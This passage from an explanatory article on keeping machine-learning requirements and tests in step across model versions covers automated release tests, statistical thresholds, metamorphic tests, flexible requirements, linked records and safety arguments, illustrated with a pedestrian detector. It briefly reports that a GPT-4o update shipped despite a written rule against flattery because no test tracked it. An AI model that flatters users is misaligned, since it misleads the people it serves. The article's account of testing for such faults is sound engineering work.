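A test can run every time the carmaker trains a model, even if nobody rereads the requirement. In the MLTE software that Maffey and colleagues describe, the team first names a property the model must have, such as finding scooter riders. A measurement then calculates a result, here the share of 1,000 labelled riders that the model finds, and a validator checks whether it is within the acceptable range. The software stores the results and compiles a report, and the team can run the same tests on the next version of the model.

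The validator's limit should be stricter than the requirement. Alenezi calls a release check statistically sound at level δ if it accepts an inadequate system with a probability of at most δ. With δ at 5% and 1,000 riders, the detector has to find at least 962, because one with a true rate of just under 95% could easily find 950 by luck. The stricter limit also makes adequate detectors more likely to fail. One with a true rate of 96.2% would pass only slightly more than half the time. A larger test set makes such failures less likely.

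*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a fixed set of tests, drawn from important cases and past failures, that is rerun whenever the language model, the prompts, the document search method or the documents change substantially. For the detector, changes that trigger a rerun would include a new camera, a compressed model and a new confidence threshold. Few evaluation tools automatically warn users when results fall below a past baseline. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) found such alerts in only 8.8% of the tools it examined, though 45.6% had dashboards.

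A metamorphic test needs no new labels. It changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, if the carmaker mirrors an image from left to right, the detector should find the same people in mirrored positions. This test might have exposed the fault in the simulated car that failed to brake for some people crossing from left to right.

Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, built a tool that runs metamorphic tests on successive versions of a text classifier. It stores the pairs of original and altered inputs, then compares how often each version handles the alteration correctly. To separate failures caused by the alteration from ordinary errors, it counts only originals that both versions classified correctly. The researchers tried ten kinds of alteration on four versions of a model, and the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough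 to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of 7,513 inputs that got the same answer after extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

Such losses may be smaller in practice than in the example, because few companies would have released the old version, which was wrong more than half the time. Hossain and colleagues also asked eight people to read the tool's reports on a comparison the researchers had prepared, and seven correctly identified the test that blocked the release. This is some evidence that the reports are clear, but the study didn't compare the tool with another method or follow a real product.

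Changing the test software can change the results. Huo, Wan and Mao (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, studied models that judge whether the events in a video are physically possible. They ran each of 506 tests in four configurations and classified each test by how many verdicts were correct. One revision of the test software changed overall accuracy by only 2.6 points but moved 214 tests into a different class. Accuracy rose even though fewer tests had correct verdicts. A carmaker that upgrades its test software should therefore rerun the old model on the upgraded software before testing the new model.

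### The objection that tests keep only what is measurable

A team that turns its requirements into tests may drop the ones it can't measure, or replace a requirement with something easier. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, gives the example of a team that translated "useful" into saving money or improving quality. A test of savings would miss other ways a product can be useful. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that people can measure something consistently, report it accurately, and still draw a conclusion it doesn't support.

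A survey by Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), reported in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, gives the objection some support. They asked 22 practitioners which properties they test, or should test, in models. About 19% of the 128 answers concerned accuracy and similar measures, far more than any other property, while drift and fairness came up only twice each. On a list of 30 properties, those in the social responsibility group, which includes fairness and safety, received the most "not important" ratings. Participants also found several of these hard to test. They may have played down what they could not measure, but Lewis and colleagues also suggest that participants may have expected someone else to handle these properties, for instance during data collection.

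Even a measurable requirement can be too narrow. Bayizere's project originally accepted a model if it found enough of the critical cases, since missing one could be fatal. One version passed by labelling almost every urgent case as critical, which would make the label useless to a nurse deciding whom to see first.

Leaving a requirement in words does not protect it either. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery but still released the GPT-4o update, because no release test tracked flattery. One practitioner in *Results-Actionability Gap* described a matrix that ties every test to a set of requirements, so the team can tell from a failed test what has gone wrong. It also shows which requirements have no test. A team can keep these requirements by naming a person who must review each new version and can block its release, as OpenAI later did when it allowed testers' impressions to stop a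 launch.

This reply works only if the reviewer has real authority. A team with a deadline will tend to trust a good accuracy score over a colleague's unease. Human review is also slow, and reviewers' standards change as they see more outputs (criteria drift). The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the list of requirements alongside the test suite, but not to write fewer tests.

### Requirements that state how they may change

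Some requirements can bend when conditions are bad. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues (2009), in *RELAX*, proposed a language for expressing this in systems that adapt while they run. Engineers go through the requirements and decide which must always hold and which the system may meet less fully for a time. They rewrite the flexible ones with phrases such as "as early as possible" and note what the flexibility depends on. One of the detector's requirements could become:

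The car SHALL warn the driver AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE after a person steps into the road.

| Part | Meaning | Entry for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| ENV | Conditions in the world that matter | How far ahead a person is visible |
| MON | What the system can observe | The reading of a light sensor |
| REL | How the observation relates to the conditions | The lower the reading, the shorter the visible distance |
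| DEP | Effects on other requirements | Earlier warnings cause more false alarms |

The requirement to brake before hitting the person would stay fixed.

As *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) explains, RELAX defines its phrases with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The carmaker might define the degree to which a warning after t seconds is "as early as possible" as

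d(t) = max(0, 1 − t)

A warning after 0.2 seconds then has a degree of 0.8, and one after 0.5 seconds has a degree of 0.5. If the car's computer is overloaded, the software can use these degrees to choose the best setting it can still run.

*Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) distinguishes probabilistic relaxation, which limits how often a system may fail, from fuzzy relaxation, which measures how well it performs. The requirement to detect 95% of people is probabilistic, because it allows the detector to miss the other 5% completely.

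*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* criticises RELAX for letting designers decide how a relaxed requirement is met, although the people who depend on the system might not accept their choice. It also finds degrees of satisfaction vague. The carmaker can remove the vagueness by writing down the formula, since d(t) is exact. But a formula makes the first criticism more pressing, because someone has to decide that a warning after half a second is half as good as an immediate one, and an engineer who tunes the software should not decide that alone.

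In 2011, Vítor Silva Souza and colleagues proposed a related idea, awareness requirements, which are requirements about the success or failure of other requirements. *Requirements-Driven Dynamic Adaptation to Mitigate Runtime Uncertainties for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) describes work of this kind as treating monitoring as a requirement. The carmaker could require that the measured detection rate never falls below 95% two months in a row. The group's evolution requirements, from 2012, specify how a requirement should change in response. If the rate does fall below 95% two months in a row, the carmaker could require the car to stop offering automatic braking at night, and to warn the driver, until a new version passes its tests. A medical device's change control plan also prepares for future changes, but to the device rather than to its requirements.

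Waiting for a second month makes false alarms rarer. With 1,000 labelled pedestrians a month, a detector with a true rate of 96.2% would measure below 95% by chance in about 2% of months, but it would do so in two consecutive months only about once in 2,000 pairs. A detector whose true rate had fallen to 94% would trigger the rule in about 80% of pairs. However, waiting also means that a detector that misses too many people stays in use for an extra month.

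These ideas have had some use with learning systems. Yamani and colleagues cite a project that gathered requirements for a surgical robot assistant with FLAGS, a language in which goals can also be fuzzy or change. The example shows people writing flexible requirements, but it does not test whether a running system with a learned model followed them safely.

All these languages depend on what engineers foresee and what the system can measure. An engineer who expects dark streets can write a rule for them, but if nobody has thought of scooter riders and labellers do not mark them, the measured rate stays above 95% and no rule applies.

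### Linked versions, debt registers and safety arguments

To reproduce how a detector behaved last year, the carmaker needs the old model and the versions of the code, the data and every other part of Alenezi's configuration that were used at the time. One part can easily go missing without anyone noticing. Bayizere found that a copy of a model without its tokenizer, which converts text into the units a model takes as input, loaded without an error and gave plausible-looking probabilities for text it could not process.

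A version record that also covers requirements and labelling rules can show when a change has been only partly carried out. In the earlier example, the data team drew boxes around scooter riders in the training images, but nobody told the test team.

| Item | Version in use | Definition of "pedestrian" it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement R-1 | 4 | People on foot and scooter riders |
| Labelling guide | 3.0 | People on foot and scooter riders |
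| Training images | 18 | People on foot and scooter riders |
| Model | 12 | People on foot and scooter riders |
| Test images | 7 | People on foot only |

A short program can compare the entries in the last column before each test and block the test if they differ. Here it would have blocked the test that wrongly rejected the better detector.

Links also help an engineer find what to update. A program follows the links from the changed requirement to everything that depends on it and marks each item as suspect until its owner has checked it. The program can miss items if some links were never recorded. If each link has a 90% chance of being recorded, the program finds an item three links away only 73% of the time (0.9<sup>3</sup>). Linking important records directly to the requirement avoids some of these misses.

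Bennaceur and colleagues' framework includes such links between system requirements and the requirements on the model and the data, but they demonstrate the framework only on their simulated car.

For updates that have to wait, Saeeda and Abraham recommend a debt register, which lists tests that a team still has to repeat and legal requirements it does not yet meet. An entry for the detector might read: "Test images lack boxes around scooter riders. Owner: test team. Repair: one week. Until then: do not use precision to reject a model." If each entry includes the consequences of waiting, the carmaker can see which repair is most urgent.

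They also recommend revising the safety argument whenever the company retrains the model or the data shift. One method builds such an argument step by step during development. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, from Bosch and the University of York, applied it to a system that detects pedestrians at crossings. A company could repeat the steps for every version and link each claim, such as "the car stops for people who step into its path", to its test results and assumptions.

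Software can insert the latest test results automatically, but the argument could then have today's date and the new model's detection rate while still assuming that everyone moves at walking pace. Someone who knows about scooters has to review the assumptions, and a carmaker that releases a model every month may not have the staff to do it thoroughly each time. It could review only the claims linked to something that has changed and reread the whole argument once a year.

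Saeeda and Abraham derived their recommendations from interviews and did not test them. Bayizere's project gives a reason for caution, because on 13 occasions a fact had been recorded correctly but nobody read it until something unrelated made people look. One file showed that every example in a test set used a phrase that was also in the training data, which made the test worthless, but people had looked only at two other entries, both zero. This was one small project with a single author, but the same problem could plausibly occur in larger ones, where more people record facts for others to read. It is safer to have a program check the record and stop the release if it finds a problem than to rely on someone reading it.

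### Which changes each method catches

The methods fail in different places. The table assumes that people use each one as its designers intended.

| Change | Forms | Tests | Flexible requirements | Linked records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The carmaker counts scooter riders as pedestrians | Help people settle the new rule | Miss it until someone updates the test images | Miss it unless someone planned for it | Identify the records to update |
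| A city switches off its street lamps | Help only if someone listed lighting as an assumption | Miss it while the test images are old | Catch it if labelled recordings reveal the misses | Find what depends on the lamps once someone reports the change |
| A new version misses people the old one found | Miss it | Catch it for cases in the test set | Catch it after release if the overall rate falls | Identify the version, but not the misses |
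| New labellers interpret a rule differently | Catch it if auditors check the disputed cases | May mistake it for a change in the model | May mistake it for a change in the model | Identify the affected batches |
| A legislature amends a law | Help people write the new requirement | Miss it until someone adds a test | Miss it unless someone planned for it | Identify the requirements based on the changed article |

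Of the four methods, tests are the best at catching a worse model, and linked records are the best at making sure a known change reaches other teams. A carmaker that can use only two should probably start with these, because a program can run both at every release. It would still need a drift detector or regular labelling of new recordings to learn about the street lamps, and people to decide what to do about them.

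This ranking is based on how the methods work rather than on trials comparing them. Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated MLTE when they introduced it in 2023, and in 2026 Lewis and colleagues listed a user study of their quality model within MLTE as future work. All 22 of their survey participants agreed that considering more properties reveals problems earlier, but that is an opinion about testing in general. The evidence for DARS, debt registers and safety arguments revised at each retraining consists of worked examples and recommendations.

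A controlled trial of linked records would be feasible. Researchers could give teams the same detector project, with half using linked records and half their usual documents. Halfway through, they would announce that scooter riders now count as pedestrians, and a week later they would check which of the eight records each team had updated. If 43% of the teams using their usual documents updated all eight, as in the earlier calculation, and linked records raised this to 80%, the trial would need about 26 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Car companies could not spare that many teams, but students or paid freelancers could take part. A company could run a smaller version by making a harmless change to one of its own labelling rules and checking which records are updated to match.
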